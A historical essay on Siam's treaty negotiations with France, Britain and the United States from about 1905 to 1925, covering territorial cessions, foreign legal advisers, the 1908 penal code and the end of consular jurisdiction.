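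British officials refused to treat their subjects differently by race. Paget offered instead to let Siam tax British landowners and buy their land compulsorily for public works, but Strobel rejected this. By the end of 1905 Paget had given up and told London that Britain would have to offer "a good deal more". Strobel could be stubborn when he thought Siam held something valuable, but he valued its outlying provinces much less.

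### The Cambodian provinces, 1907

In February 1907 Strobel passed through Paris again on his way back from leave, and French officials hinted that they wanted to redraw the Cambodian frontier. When he reached Bangkok, he found a French demand for Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon. In return France would give back Trat and hand over Dan Sai, a wedge of land on the north-eastern frontier. Because this exchange heavily favoured France, Strobel asked for jurisdiction over France's Asian subjects as well. France agreed, and the two sides signed on 23 March after barely a month of talks.

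Asians who registered with the French consul after that date came under the ordinary Siamese courts. Those already registered went before International Courts, special Siamese courts for cases involving foreigners. The consul could still take over their cases, but he lost this right in each area of law as Siam passed legislation covering it. Both groups could now own land and travel freely, and they paid the same taxes as Siamese. French citizens remained under the jurisdiction of their consuls.

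In 1897 the King had refused to cede much the same territory. The French foreign minister, Hanotaux, had said he would settle the dispute over who counted as a protégé only if Siam ceded Battambang and Angkor, which lies near Siem Reap. The terms in 1907 were better for Siam. It got Trat back, and most of the protégés would eventually come under Siamese courts, regardless of who had registered them.

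In an article on the American advisers, Numnonda calls the treaty a "master stroke" by Strobel. Numnonda's earlier thesis is more cautious, suggesting that France may have grown tired of defending protégés who differed little from the Siamese, or may have been willing to give up any such rights for land. It also cites the historian Lawrence Palmer Briggs, who noted a general feeling that the Anglo-French agreement of 1896 had already decided the provinces' fate. The thesis is more convincing. Strobel did well to see that France badly wanted the land and to ask for something it could easily give up, but he could not have got that concession if France had not wanted territory.

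### The offer to Britain

In April 1907, about a month after the French treaty, Strobel told Paget that the time had come for Britain to acquire territory in the Malay Peninsula. He suggested Kedah, Kelantan and Trengganu, in return for concessions on jurisdiction. Paget wrote to London that "the advantage of the bargain would appear to be entirely on our side". The Foreign Office doubted that the Siamese would follow their adviser. Some colonial officials wanted still more land, but a Foreign Office official who looked at the map thought that asking for it "would have a bad look".

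The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told Paget to let the Siamese raise the subject. Strobel agreed to tell his government, if talks opened, that the idea was entirely his own. This was true, and it meant nobody in Siam had authorised him to suggest it.

King Chulalongkorn had left for Europe on 27 March and did not return until November. In July rumours of the talks reached the Siamese legation in London, which annoyed Strobel. Although he was Siam's adviser, he warned the British diplomat Paget, who was then in England, to give the legation no hint of the talks, especially about territory. Strobel sounded out Prince Damrong, the interior minister, who was discouraging, and decided to wait for the King and use his personal influence.

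On 23 November, six days after the King's return, Strobel told him about the approaches to Paget. The King replied that he had no interest in Kelantan or Trengganu and that Strobel could do whatever he liked with them, but he would not commit himself on Kedah.

Strobel wanted to be rid of the states partly because Siam controlled them only weakly. In 1903 Sir Frank Swettenham, a senior British colonial official, had visited Kelantan to turn its Sultan against Siam and had persuaded him to replace the Siamese elephant flag with a white one. The Sultan of Trengganu quietly ignored Siamese authority, and Westengard thought Kedah was "running wild". Strobel compared giving up the states to amputating diseased limbs to save the body, and warned that Britain would otherwise take them one day without paying anything.

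The warning was sensible, because Sir John Anderson, the British governor in Singapore, had already urged London to make Siam surrender its claims to all the northern Malay states. But Strobel thought too little of the land to bargain well over it. He said that, appearances aside, he would rather give these territories away than have to keep them. Paget thought them bigger, richer and "incomparably more valuable" than the provinces France had taken, so Siam should have been able to demand a lot in return. By naming three whole states at the start, Strobel showed the British how much Siam could spare before he knew what they would offer.

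### What Siam gained and lost in 1909

Formal talks began in December 1907, and the British soon asked for more land. Strobel refused to discuss Pattani, a Malay province further north, and said "we had better abandon the negotiations at once". But he gave up Perlis. After his death Paget asked for the Langkawi islands and southern Rahman too. The Siamese offered both in return for lowering the interest on the planned railway loan from 4 to 3¾ per cent, which would have saved them at most £10,000 a year on a loan of £4 million. Paget saw no connection between the land and the loan, and Siam handed over the land and still paid 4 per cent.

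Siam did better on jurisdiction. Britain would not distinguish between its white and Asian subjects, so the British treaty, unlike the French one, brought Europeans under Siamese courts as well. The change affected many people, since about 10,000 Asians in Siam had British protection as early as 1892.

Strobel was willing to put all of these people under the International Courts. The King was not, and after Strobel's death he insisted that anyone who registered after the treaty should go before the ordinary Siamese courts. He argued that Siam could not accept less from Britain than it had got from France, because France would then demand the same terms. Paget gave way in return for guarantees about European judges and legal advisers, so the King got a better clause on this point than Strobel had been ready to accept.

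Britain also gave up the secret convention of 1897, and with it its veto over concessions in the peninsula. Siam promised instead not to let other powers acquire coaling stations or strategic harbours there. Paget's draft extended this promise to land near British India. Westengard objected that such a vague phrase might cover Bangkok, and Paget accepted all his amendments.

Strobel had told Siamese officials that ending the convention was the main thing Siam would gain by giving up the Malay states. But the public did not know the convention existed. Westengard and the ministers wanted to publish its cancellation. The King refused because he feared that France, Germany and the Netherlands would accuse him of making secret promises to Britain. Most people in Siam therefore could not judge whether the treaty was worth the land. The government of British India printed the convention by mistake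 in 1910.

The loan came from the Federated Malay States, a group of British-protected states to the south. Britain mainly wanted to keep the Germans who ran Siam's railway department away from the peninsula. Siam agreed to build and run the new line separately until it was finished, and to appoint a British chief engineer, but it rejected any wording that obliged it to consult the lender. It also turned down a loan at 3¾ per cent that would have let the Federated Malay States build the line. The 4 per cent Siam paid to keep control was fair, since two British businessmen had earlier proposed to build the line if Siam guaranteed them 5 per cent.

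The lenders also took over the debts that the ceded states owed Siam and paid nearly £400,000. British subjects gained the land rights that Strobel had withheld in 1905. He had asked Britain to support higher import duties, but the treaty kept the old limit of three per cent.

Many princes and officials at court thought Siam had given up too much. French, Danish and Italian subjects already came before the International Courts in parts of the country, and the officials believed that Siam would have to give up less each year to end extraterritoriality. Later events partly support them, because Britain gave up much more in 1925 and took no land for it. But Siam would have had to wait sixteen years, and Britain might well have taken the Malay states in the meantime. Siam was probably right to make the exchange, though it could have got more for the states if Strobel had waited for the British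 to ask, or had at least consulted the ministers about what to seek in return.

### Paget's threats and the question of loyalty

In February 1908, a month after Strobel's death, Westengard and Paget completed a draft treaty. The King refused to consider it because he disliked the railway terms. Paget went on leave in July, and by the end of the year even ministers who had supported the talks had lost interest. Strobel had spent about half of his four years in Siam's service on home leave, but government offices had come to rely on him so much that they saved important business for his return. Westengard did not yet have Strobel's influence.

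Numnonda's two accounts differ on how Paget broke the deadlock. In the thesis, Paget announced that he would leave Bangkok on 10 March 1909 whether or not Siam had signed. In the article, he threatened to go home unless the government negotiated through Westengard. The American dispatch cited for this threat dates from January 1908, two weeks after Strobel's death, so Paget probably made both threats, about a year apart. Westengard used the March deadline to persuade the King, who consented just before Paget was due to leave.

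A government should be suspicious when the other side insists on choosing its negotiator. Paget had one innocent reason to insist on Westengard. Strobel had kept the details to a very small circle, so few other people knew what the two sides had already agreed. But Paget must also have expected to do better with Westengard than with the princes. Numnonda writes that after Strobel died, new suggestions from the Siamese side tended "to weaken the case for England as presented by Strobel" and to strengthen Siam's. Numnonda admires Strobel and did not mean this as an accusation, but Strobel was Siam's paid adviser and should not have been presenting England's case.

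There is no sign that either man took orders or money from a foreign government. The American minister in Bangkok complained in 1916 that Westengard had neglected American interests while Siam appointed 177 British subjects to its service. The King was certain of Strobel's loyalty. He had never attended a foreigner's funeral in Siam before, but he went to Strobel's and lit the pyre himself.

Strobel's fault was deciding too much himself. He could defend the secrecy, since a leak would have alerted Germany and given his rivals at court time to organise. He also never hid from the British that he would need the King's consent in the end. But he made the offer before he had that consent, and Paget could hold him to it even if the King had doubts.

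The secrecy also excluded people who had to carry out the treaty. Prince Rabi, the justice minister, was responsible for the courts that would now try British subjects. When the governments ratified the treaty in July 1909, he complained bitterly that the foreign minister had never officially told him its terms on jurisdiction. Strobel had died eighteen months earlier, so Devawongse and Westengard share the blame, but they were continuing his practice.

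### The people in the ceded territories

Nobody seems to have asked the people of the Cambodian provinces what they wanted in 1907. Hamilton King, the American minister in Bangkok, called the provinces "French" in sentiment and language, but he must have meant Cambodian.

More evidence survives from the Malay states. Neither government consulted the sultans, who learned of the transfer from rumours and the Singapore newspapers. In 1908 the Sultan of Kedah had contacted the Foreign Office to make sure he could put his views to British ministers before they settled anything, but they signed without hearing him. He said that Siam had sold his country and people "as one sells a bullock", and that he could forgive Britain, which owed him nothing, but not Siam.

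The Sultan of Kelantan preferred to stay with Siam. He wrote to King Chulalongkorn in protest and sent his chief minister to Bangkok. W. A. Graham, Siam's adviser in Kelantan, asked Prince Damrong by letter whether the rumours were true and received no answer. The Sultan of Trengganu called the Siamese thieves who were giving away what did not belong to them. He hurriedly sent Bangkok the *bunga mas*, the golden flowers that Malay rulers gave as tribute, to remind it that Siam was only his overlord.

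Those who defend the treaty as a skilful exchange point out that Siam had little real power in these states, and that it traded a weak claim, which it might soon have lost anyway, for courts, a railway and a more secure frontier. According to Numnonda, the King and his ministers were increasingly convinced by the end of 1909 that they had done well. Their argument is plausible from Bangkok's point of view.

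But if Siam barely governed Trengganu, it had little right to hand it to Britain. Even the British Colonial Office concluded that Siam had ceded "something less than sovereignty", and Britain had to make separate agreements with the rulers afterwards. Siam had complained for decades that foreign powers disposed of its rights without its consent, yet it did the same to the sultans. If the two governments had consulted them, at least one sultan would have refused, which is probably one reason the governments didn't ask.

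Strobel's duty was to advise the Siamese government, not the sultans. But as the sultans' overlord, that government owed them some protection, and a good adviser would have pointed this out. Strobel seems to have thought of the sultans mainly as a source of trouble.

Some of the rulers gained little from the change. Under Kelantan's agreement of 1910, the Sultan had to "follow and give effect to" his British adviser's advice on everything except religion and Malay custom. The Sultan of Kedah resisted signing an agreement until 1923. In it, Britain promised not to transfer its rights over Kedah to another power, or merge the state with its neighbours, without his written consent.

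## The foreign lawyers who wrote Siam's codes and sat in its courts

The treaties of 1907 and 1909 gave Siam jurisdiction over many foreigners, but some of that jurisdiction depended on laws Siam had not yet written. Under the French treaty, printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1908), France's registered Asian subjects would move from the International Courts to the ordinary Siamese courts only when Siam's codes were in force. Under the British treaty's Jurisdiction Protocol, in the Directory and Chronicle's *Treaty Between Great Britain and Siam* (1911), British consuls kept the right of evocation in each area of law until Siam promulgated a code covering that area and sent the text to the British legation.

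The lawyers drafting codes in Bangkok could therefore win back jurisdiction without another round of talks. Britain had to receive each text, but this clause gave it no right to reject one. Critics of Inoue's plan in Japan had feared that it would give foreign powers such a right.

### The Belgians and Masao

Siam had employed foreign lawyers in its courts since the 1890s. Robert Kirkpatrick, the first of the Belgians whom Rolin-Jaequemyns recruited, arrived in May 1894. *Jurisdiction over Foreigners in Siam* (1922) cites Bangkok directories that list him as legal adviser to the Ministry of Justice in 1895, a judge of the Court of Appeal in 1898 and a member of the Supreme Court in 1899. He went home seriously ill that year. By 1900 the ministry had nine foreign legal advisers and assistants. One of them, a Belgian named Schlesser, sat on the Supreme Court while serving as the ministry's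 principal adviser.

The Belgians were also drafting laws, but too slowly for the government. Kidthang (2004) adds in *Georges Padoux* that some Siamese and foreign governments disliked their monopoly and thought the new laws looked too much like Belgium's. In 1897 Siam therefore hired Masao Tokichi, a Japanese lawyer with a doctorate from Yale, to speed up the work and make it more international.

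In *The New Penal Code of Siam*, a talk he gave in Bangkok in July 1908, Masao said that Boissonade's penal code for Japan did not cover foreigners who committed certain offences against the country from abroad, such as forging its money. According to Masao, Boissonade thought the end of consular courts was too far off for this to matter. The gap became obvious when the powers agreed to give up those courts in the 1890s, and it helped make a new Japanese code necessary. Siam's code therefore covered foreigners who forged its money or plotted against its King from abroad, although in 1908 many foreigners still answered only to their consuls.

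### Padoux and France's interest

The French wanted a share of this work. When King Chulalongkorn visited Europe in 1897, the French government told him that he could easily show goodwill by hiring French officials, but he hired very few. According to Kidthang, the convention of February 1904 then required Siam to employ a French adviser at the Ministry of Justice.

From Paris, Phraya Suriya recommended Georges Padoux, a consular officer who had been a senior official in the French administration of Tunisia. Suriya found him intelligent and agreeable, which he considered rare in a Frenchman. Padoux's English was weak, but Suriya thought the candidates who spoke it better had worse manners or came from a lower social class.

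The King refused to appoint Padoux until the French parliament ratified the convention. The French chargé d'affaires, Boissonnas, objected that the appointment would add nothing to Siam's obligation, which depended on ratification anyway. He was right about the law, but France had never ratified its 1902 convention, and the appointment was something France wanted that Siam could still withhold. Parliament ratified the new convention in December, and Padoux was at work in Bangkok early in 1905.

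Siam had less freedom in this appointment than when it hired Strobel, but much more than Korea had in appointing Stevens. France fixed the adviser's nationality and ministry, but Siam had a say in who was chosen. Padoux also became a judge of the Court of Appeal and an intermediary with the French legation in disputes over protégés. Kidthang says that this noticeably reduced the friction between the two governments. The appointment also gave a former French official a place in Siam's legislation, courts and diplomacy at once.

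He used his position to extend French influence. Under the next king, Vajiravudh, he proposed sending law students to France or Germany instead of only to England, remodelling the law school on French lines, and hiring French teachers. This suited France, but it also made sense for Siam, which had by then chosen codes in the continental European style while its judges knew mainly English law.

### Whether to have codes at all

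That choice had divided the government. Prince Rabi, the justice minister, who had studied law at Oxford, told the King that he wanted codes but doubted Siam was ready for them. He said that they had taken Germany twenty years and Japan fifteen, that they would be expensive, and that they would benefit citizens while restricting officials. Stewart Black, a former British vice-consul who advised the Ministry of Justice, preferred no codes because the existing law was "elastic". Prince Damrong replied that difficulty and expense were no reason to give up something that could be done.

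Siam chose codes partly because most of the treaty powers had them and would more readily accept a legal system like their own. Strobel thought a penal code should come first, as a step towards Siamese jurisdiction over the powers' Asian subjects.

The advisers tended to recommend the kind of law they already knew. Black favoured the English approach, while the Belgian Schlesser and the Frenchman Padoux favoured European codes. Masao wanted to follow Japan's latest revision. Siam employed all of them, so it could compare their advice.

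### The penal code of 1908

The code took more than ten years:

1. In 1897 the King appointed a commission that included Prince Rabi, Rolin-Jaequemyns, Kirkpatrick and Masao.
2. In July 1898 Masao finished a draft based on the Indian and Japanese penal codes.
3. In 1901 Masao and Schlesser completed a second draft. Schlesser later revised it alone in Belgium, after he had left Siam's service.
4. In 1905 Padoux took over. He drafted with a Bangkok lawyer, William Tilleke, and two Siamese judges, and a committee of ministers under Damrong reviewed their work. Padoux decided that the old draft was really English law in the form of a code, and started again.
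5. The *Draft proposed penal code for the kingdom of Siam* (1906), a 170-page English text, has the Siamese date for August 1905 on its title page.
6. The government published the final *Penal Code* (1908) in its gazette on 1 June, and it came into force on 21 September.

Siam's old law on quarrels graded an assault partly by the object the attacker had used. One article listed about thirty objects, including the back of a knife, a lump of earth and a rhinoceros horn, and the next dealt with the worse wounds caused by fire, hot water or metal. Padoux saw that the lists limited a judge's freedom, but also that they left him with no rule to apply when someone used an object that was not on them. The new code replaced them with general rules that graded the offence by its seriousness. The old law had also ordered courts to cut off the fingers of anyone who wounded a parent. Under the new code,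 foreign diplomats could no longer cite such penalties as a reason to keep their own courts.

Padoux borrowed most often from the Italian and Dutch codes, and he dropped the French division of offences into three classes. He also kept Siamese rules that still worked, such as the rule against punishing children under seven.

The code was also designed for inexperienced judges. English law usually set only a maximum sentence and left the rest to the judge, which Masao thought required men who were "almost superhuman". Siam's code also set a minimum, though it allowed a wider range than French law, so that a judge with fair training could apply it.

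C. Naylor, a British lawyer who had long practised in Siam's criminal courts, told the same meeting that the code reduced judges to machines. He was hardly impartial, since he called most Siamese criminals "infantile" and regretted that the code left out whipping. But he argued that Siam would gain more from abler and better-paid judges than from new laws. Another speaker pointed out that only about 7 per cent of candidates passed the examination for judges. Britain was then negotiating over the trial of British subjects in Siamese courts, and Naylor warned that the courts would need radical changes first.

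### The later codes

The civil law took much longer. A *Draft Civil and Commercial Code for the Kingdom of Siam* (1914) was in print by the year Padoux left to advise the Chinese government. In *Le Fonds Georges Padoux à l'université Chulalongkorn*, De Bernon (2026) describes drafts and letters among Padoux's papers in Bangkok and credits him with contributing to this code as well. Other French lawyers, including René Guyon, continued the work.

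In 1922 *Jurisdiction over Foreigners in Siam* predicted that the civil and commercial code would be ready that year and described the other codes as well advanced. But according to Suthiwartnarueput, in *From Extraterritoriality to Equality*, Siam did not finish its codes until 1935. In February 1934 a government official asked the Office of the Legislative Adviser (1934) whether the King had to approve a death sentence, and the office still relied on a "transitory" criminal procedure act from 1896 in its answer. While a code was delayed, the consuls also kept their right to intervene in the area of law it covered, unless a new treaty ended that right.

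### The European on the bench

Britain did not rely on codes alone. Section 4 of the 1909 protocol required a European in the court of first instance, the court that first hears a case. His role depended on the British subject's ancestry and side in the case:

| British subject in the case | The European's role |
|---|---|
| Defendant or accused, of Asian descent | Sits as legal adviser |
| Plaintiff or complainant, not of Asian descent | Sits as judge |
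| Defendant or accused, not of Asian descent | Sits as judge, and his opinion prevails |

The rule applied in the ordinary Siamese courts as well as the International Courts. Two European judges also had to sign every judgment on appeal. The consul received notice of appeals from the International Courts and could add a written opinion to the record. This reduced Britain's power, because under the 1883 treaty its consul-general had made the final decision on appeals in northern Siam when the defendant was British.

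### A debt case in Chiang Mai

Suppose that in 1910 a Siamese rice dealer in Chiang Mai sues an Indian cloth merchant over a debt. The merchant registered as a British subject before the treaty, so the case goes to an International Court. Paget agreed in notes exchanged on the day of the treaty that an ordinary provincial court could serve as one. The Directory and Chronicle also prints these notes.

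A European legal adviser sits with the Siamese judges. Because the merchant is of Asian descent, the adviser need not be a judge and his opinion does not bind the court. The merchant may ask to move the trial to Bangkok if he distrusts the local court.

Before judgment, the British consul can still evoke the case by sending the judges a signed request. They must then transfer the case to the consular court, where he decides it himself. He can do this because the defendant is British and Siam has no civil code yet. If the merchant were accused of theft instead, the consul could not remove the case once the legation had the text of the penal code, which covers theft.

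If the consul does not intervene in the debt case, the Siamese judges decide it. The loser can appeal to Bangkok, where two European judges must sign the judgment, and then to the Supreme Court on a question of law.

If the rice dealer instead sues a Scottish teak merchant over a debt, the European sits as a judge, and if he finds for the Scot, the Scot wins, even if every Siamese judge disagrees. If the Scot sues the rice dealer, the European still sits as a judge, but the protocol doesn't let him overrule his colleagues.

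### Whom such a judge served

Before the treaty, British subjects answered to His Britannic Majesty's Court for Siam. According to *H.B.M. Subjects in Siam*, the British King appointed its judges from barristers of at least five years' standing. Under the protocol, Siam employed the European judges and advisers. They had to be European but did not have to be British, and in 1922 the ministry's foreign lawyers were British, French and Belgian. Siam could choose among nationalities and let a contract lapse if it disliked a man's work.

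But Siam had to fill the seat. Because it wanted Britain to give up the guarantee, it had reason to appoint men the British legation trusted. In his note asking for eventual release, Prince Devawongse made a point of praising Black's work on the courts.

A judge should favour neither the government that employs him nor the one that insists on his presence. Siam made that harder by using its legal advisers as judges. In 1922 its Judicial Adviser and four of its five Legal Advisers also sat on the higher courts, so the same man could advise the government and then hear its case against a foreigner. This gave British defendants some reason to worry, while Siamese plaintiffs had reason to worry about having a European judge. *Jurisdiction over Foreigners in Siam* was written by one of these judges, and the journal's editors had to add a note because he had failed to mention it.

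### A step towards full jurisdiction, or foreign control in another form

Those who see the guarantee as a step forward can point to the notes of 1909, in which Siam asked Britain to consider ending it when it was "no longer needed", judge the question on its merits and expect nothing in return. Paget agreed. Having ceded four Malay states to gain jurisdiction, Siam had good reason to get this in writing. The practical burden was also smaller than it looks, because Siam had been voluntarily putting Europeans on its bench for a decade. Siamese judges could learn from working beside them, and the judgments came from Siamese courts.

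But the guarantee had no end date, and Britain would decide when Siam no longer needed it. Each new code automatically ended evocation in its area of law, but even a complete set of codes would not have removed the European from the court. The rule also ranked British subjects by descent, since only white defendants got a judge who could overrule the Siamese judges. British officials had refused to separate their white and Asian subjects when Strobel wanted jurisdiction over the Asians alone.

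The guarantee did more to move Siam toward control of its own courts than to hide continued foreign control, mainly because Siam chose the judges and the consul lost his final say on appeals. But the European advisers' power to overrule Siamese judges is hard to defend, even as a temporary measure. The requirement that two European judges sign appeal judgments already protected British defendants against a bad judgment, and Siam could have offered that protection without telling its own judges that their votes did not count.

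## How Siam won the remaining treaties, 1909–1937

After the British treaty of 1909, Americans and most other Europeans in Siam were still under the jurisdiction of their own consuls, and the government still could not tax imports at more than three per cent. France and Britain had already taken the border territories they wanted, so Siam had little left to offer. It nevertheless signed new treaties with twelve governments between 1920 and 1926, and in 1936 it gave notice that it would end these treaties and the last foreign privileges.

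### Westengard and the missionaries

Jens Westengard started with his own country, the United States. According to Oblas, in *A Very Small Part of World Affairs*, Westengard gave the American minister in Bangkok, Hamilton King, a draft treaty on 8 August 1909. The draft would have replaced American consular jurisdiction with a most-favoured-nation clause, so Americans would have kept a privilege only as long as some other power still held it.

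Hamilton King supported the idea but warned that American missionaries might oppose it. They held land for churches, schools and hospitals without clear title, and they feared what Siamese courts might do. He suggested that Siam promise them proper deeds in a letter attached to the treaty. Westengard got his government's approval, and three months later he explained the plan to the Presbyterian mission board in New York. The board told the State Department of its "cordial readiness" to put its missionaries under Siamese courts.

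In Washington, Westengard met Ransford Miller, the head of the State Department's Far Eastern bureau. Miller said that China and Korea would ask for whatever Siam got, so the United States needed a general rule, which should require a country to finish its legal codes first. He cited the 1894 American treaty with Japan. But he asked what else Siam wanted and offered a commercial treaty that would let the country set its own customs duties, subject to most-favoured-nation treatment. He later wrote to Westengard that the Americans were all the more willing to help because an "American like yourself" held such an important post.

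Westengard urged Prince Devawongse to accept. He argued that Siam could not pay for modern government out of a three per cent duty, and that if it revised its treaties piece by piece it would pay "heavy prices for slight advantage". Devawongse objected to the rule about codes. Britain had already put its subjects under Siamese courts before the codes were complete. If Siam now agreed to wait for the codes, Britain and France might refuse to discuss anything more until the codes were finished. King Vajiravudh, who had succeeded his father in 1910, agreed with Devawongse and rejected the offer in October 1912.

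Devawongse was probably right, because Siam did not finish its codes until 1935 and Americans would have stayed under their consuls for another 23 years. The customs clause was also worth less than it appeared, because American goods would have kept the three per cent rate for as long as any other power had it. But Westengard was right that the government needed the revenue, which it did not get until 1927.

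### Four more years of delay

Westengard went back to Washington in 1913 and 1914 to ask for terms like Britain's. He retired from Siam's service in 1914 but kept working on the treaty. The State Department kept giving reasons to wait, and at one point it wanted to settle with Turkey first. Westengard asked William Jennings Bryan, the secretary of state, whether a law-abiding country should be refused because another had acted unlawfully. Bryan's successor, Robert Lansing, told Westengard that the war in Europe came first.

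The next obstacle came in 1915, when William Hornibrook, the new American minister in Bangkok, wanted an American legal adviser present whenever an American was a party to a case. Westengard replied that Siam had never promised this to any country, and that it chose its legal advisers on their qualifications. Most of them were European because the salary was modest. Hornibrook then sent a favourable report, and by February 1916 the State Department had a draft that Westengard approved. The draft would give Siam control of its courts and customs, subject to most-favoured-nation treatment. The Americans also wanted an article on religious tolerance, which Siam was willing to accept, but the talks stopped when the United States entered the war in April 1917.

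On 3 March 1916, within weeks of the draft, Hornibrook complained to Washington that Siam had replaced American officials with British and French ones, with at least the tacit approval of Westengard. He also said that Westengard had given the legation no information or support and had been more of a liability than an asset to American interests.

An American diplomat could reasonably be annoyed by this, but the Siamese had good reason to be pleased, because they were not paying Westengard to find jobs for Americans or keep the American legation informed. Strobel had given them more reason to complain over the Malay states.

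### Pitkin and the smaller post

Wolcott Pitkin, a young lawyer who had been attorney general in Puerto Rico, succeeded Westengard in 1915. The government then abolished the title of General Adviser and made Pitkin Adviser in Foreign Affairs. He objected that he would have less influence with the great powers, and that foreigners in Bangkok would conclude that Siam did not fully trust him. Vajiravudh answered that a General Adviser had to be the oldest of the foreign advisers and to have held high office, or the others would "feel uneasy in their minds".

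Numnonda, in *The American Foreign Affairs Advisers in Thailand, 1917-1940*, links the change to a wider policy of "Siam for the Siamese", under which the government moved foreigners out of executive posts. Numnonda adds that other legations, especially the British, wanted the General Adviser's post abolished. Numnonda and Oblas both say that Westengard himself recommended the change, but they disagree about Hornibrook. Numnonda lists him among its supporters, while Oblas cites letters showing that he protested in December 1915 and that the State Department asked Siam two months later to keep the old title. The letters make Oblas's account more convincing on this point.

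The new adviser ran a branch of the Foreign Ministry staffed by ten or twelve young Siamese diplomats. He gave technical advice. Strobel had kept in personal touch with the foreign legations every day, but the new adviser was not supposed to. The office also trained the men who would later supervise its work. Prince Traidos, a future foreign minister, spent three years there as an apprentice. Prince Charoon, who became minister in Paris, started as a student assistant, as did Phraya Prabha and Phraya Buri, who later headed the legations in Washington and London.

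Pitkin left in 1917. He later wrote a brief for treaty revision, in which he argued that Siam's old treaties had become "inapplicable" to present conditions. He took that word from the Covenant of the League of Nations. He also said that a fair settlement would strengthen the League.

### James, Charoon and the French offer

Pitkin and Westengard both recommended the next adviser, Eldon James, who had been dean of the University of Missouri's law school. The Siamese minister in Washington interviewed him and liked his "unusually pleasant manner", but doubted his qualifications because James had little experience of government.

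At the end of 1918 France offered Siam a treaty on jurisdiction like Britain's of 1909. Siam had joined the war on the Allied side in 1917 and hoped for better terms. James told Devawongse that jurisdiction over 225 Frenchmen mattered little, and that Siam should insist on control of its customs duties. France wanted its citizens to be able to live and own property anywhere in the country. James warned that if Siam granted this in return for jurisdiction alone, it would have little left to offer for control of its tariff.

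Prince Charoon, who was leading Siam's delegation to the Paris Peace Conference, wanted to go much further and end foreign interference in Siamese courts altogether. He had studied law at Cambridge and qualified as an English barrister. He first objected to the French draft because he believed that Britain's right to European legal advisers would end once the codes were complete. James checked the 1909 treaty and found that this was true only of the International Courts. Charoon admitted his mistake but kept to his aim. On 22 February 1919 he presented the British delegation with a draft treaty giving Siam full control of its courts and customs, and he also gave it to the French and Americans.

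James learned of this when Gaston Kahn, the French minister, came to his office and angrily asked what Siam was doing. James had to say he did not know. He wanted to keep the new draft from Kahn for the time being, because the talks in Bangkok were going well, but Devawongse insisted on showing it to Kahn. Kahn broke off the talks and left to continue them in Paris.

James had also predicted that Britain would not accept a most-favoured-nation clause, because it would let other governments decide how long Britain kept a right it valued. At the end of October 1919, the British Foreign Office did refuse to reopen the question until the other powers had signed treaties like Britain's. France then asked for more than it had sought in Bangkok, including two foreign judges on Siam's Supreme Court. In 1923 Devawongse still blamed Charoon for losing the earlier French offer.

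Charoon had misjudged the conference, and he admitted at the time that Siam was "really a very small part of the world affairs". Siam lost six years, but the treaty that France signed in 1925 was better than Kahn's draft. It covered customs duties as well as jurisdiction, as James had recommended in 1918, while the draft had covered only jurisdiction.

### The Paris meeting and the American treaty

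On 2 September 1919 Charoon brought James and four other Siamese officials together in Paris to agree on a common approach. They decided to ask for customs autonomy as well as jurisdiction, and to make every guarantee temporary. Phraya Buri suggested that if a power wanted an assurance about duties, Siam should promise maximum rates for a fixed period in a separate exchange of letters. They also approved four fallback offers for Britain, in order of preference. The one Charoon liked best would have kept legal advisers for European subjects only, until the codes were in force.

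Charoon had earlier wanted a Siamese negotiator for Washington who could make a "social splash", but by the time of the meeting he wanted James. President Woodrow Wilson was sympathetic and, as James noted, a keen Presbyterian with an interest in the missions. James wanted to start before the American elections delayed everything for two or three years. Devawongse preferred to bring James back to Bangkok if Europe no longer needed him, so the officials in Paris had to telegraph a second time for permission.

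The talks resumed in March 1920. James asked for a definite date on which all American jurisdiction would end, preferably the day Siam completed its codes. Charoon, from Paris, also pressed the negotiators to get a time limit. The treaty signed on 16 December 1920 had these main terms:

- **Courts.** Americans came under Siamese courts, but American officials kept a right of evocation.
- **The time limit.** Evocation would end five years after all the codes were in force.
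- **Customs.** Siam could set any duty on American goods, provided that all the other treaty powers agreed to the same without compensation.
- **Duration.** Either side could end the treaty after ten years, on a year's notice, and this would not revive the old treaties.

Numnonda says only that evocation would last five years. A later Siamese memorandum, in the Office of the Historian's *The Siamese Ministry for Foreign Affairs to the American Legation in Siam*, shows that the five years began when all the codes were in force. The last codes took effect on 1 October 1935, so the right could have lasted until 1940. James had obtained a fixed period, but its starting date depended on how quickly Siam's lawyers finished the codes.

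Devawongse disliked this clause. The Americans wanted evocation in the ordinary courts as well, and for longer than Britain had it under the 1909 treaty. He doubted that Britain would negotiate after seeing such a treaty. James, Charoon, Prabha and Buri urged him to sign, and he eventually agreed.

They were right to press him, because the United States asked for no land or money and Siam now had the precedent France required. Kahn had said in December 1919 that France would not discuss customs until the United States or Britain had done so.

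The customs clause resembles the one that ruined Japan's 1878 convention with the United States. But that entire convention had depended on the other powers, while Siam gained jurisdiction over Americans as soon as its treaty took effect in 1921. The words "without compensation" may also have helped Siam in later talks. They gave it a good reason to refuse to compensate any government for its consent, because doing so would risk losing the American concession.

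### Sayre and the assault at Rajburi

James advised on the European talks until 1923, but they made little progress. Siam still needed ten European governments to give up rights for nothing in return, and some of them had substantial commercial interests in the country. On the recommendation of Roscoe Pound, dean of Harvard Law School, the Siamese government hired Francis Sayre, an assistant professor there. Sayre was Woodrow Wilson's son-in-law, and Numnonda suggests this may have been his main distinction.

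Sayre had agreed to serve for one year. In May 1924 he told King Vajiravudh that he was leaving because of his children's health. The King mentioned that talks with the European envoys in Bangkok had repeatedly failed. Sayre said that Siam should appeal directly to the governments in Europe, and the King asked whether he would do it.

When Sayre arrived in Paris, only points of wording were left, because Charoon had negotiated with the French from 1919 to 1923 and had obtained their main proposal. But in January 1925 news came that a man had assaulted a Frenchwoman at Rajburi, west of Bangkok, and the French foreign ministry postponed the signing. Its negotiator, Ferdinand Pila, assured Sayre that France would not exploit the incident, but said that it would need more guarantees if hatred of foreigners had been the motive.

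Sayre thought Siam had to convince the French public as well as the ministry, and he asked for a foreign legal adviser to attend the preliminary investigation. Vajiravudh promised full and prompt justice. Pila then agreed that France would sign as soon as the investigators reported, even if their findings were unfavourable.

The investigators found that the attacker had been drunk, but the Siamese government had forgotten to send a foreign adviser to the inquiry. The French ministry could no longer tell its critics that a European had watched it, and seemed to want to wait for the trial before signing. Sayre persuaded the ministry to sign at once, with a note reserving France's right to reopen talks on judicial safeguards if the trial revealed something serious. The two sides signed on 14 February.

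Charoon deserves most of the credit for the terms of the treaty, but Sayre rescued the signing. Sayre told Prince Traidos, by then foreign minister, that quick confirmation was vital for the talks with the other European powers, and nine days later Sayre was in the British foreign secretary's office.

### Twelve days in London

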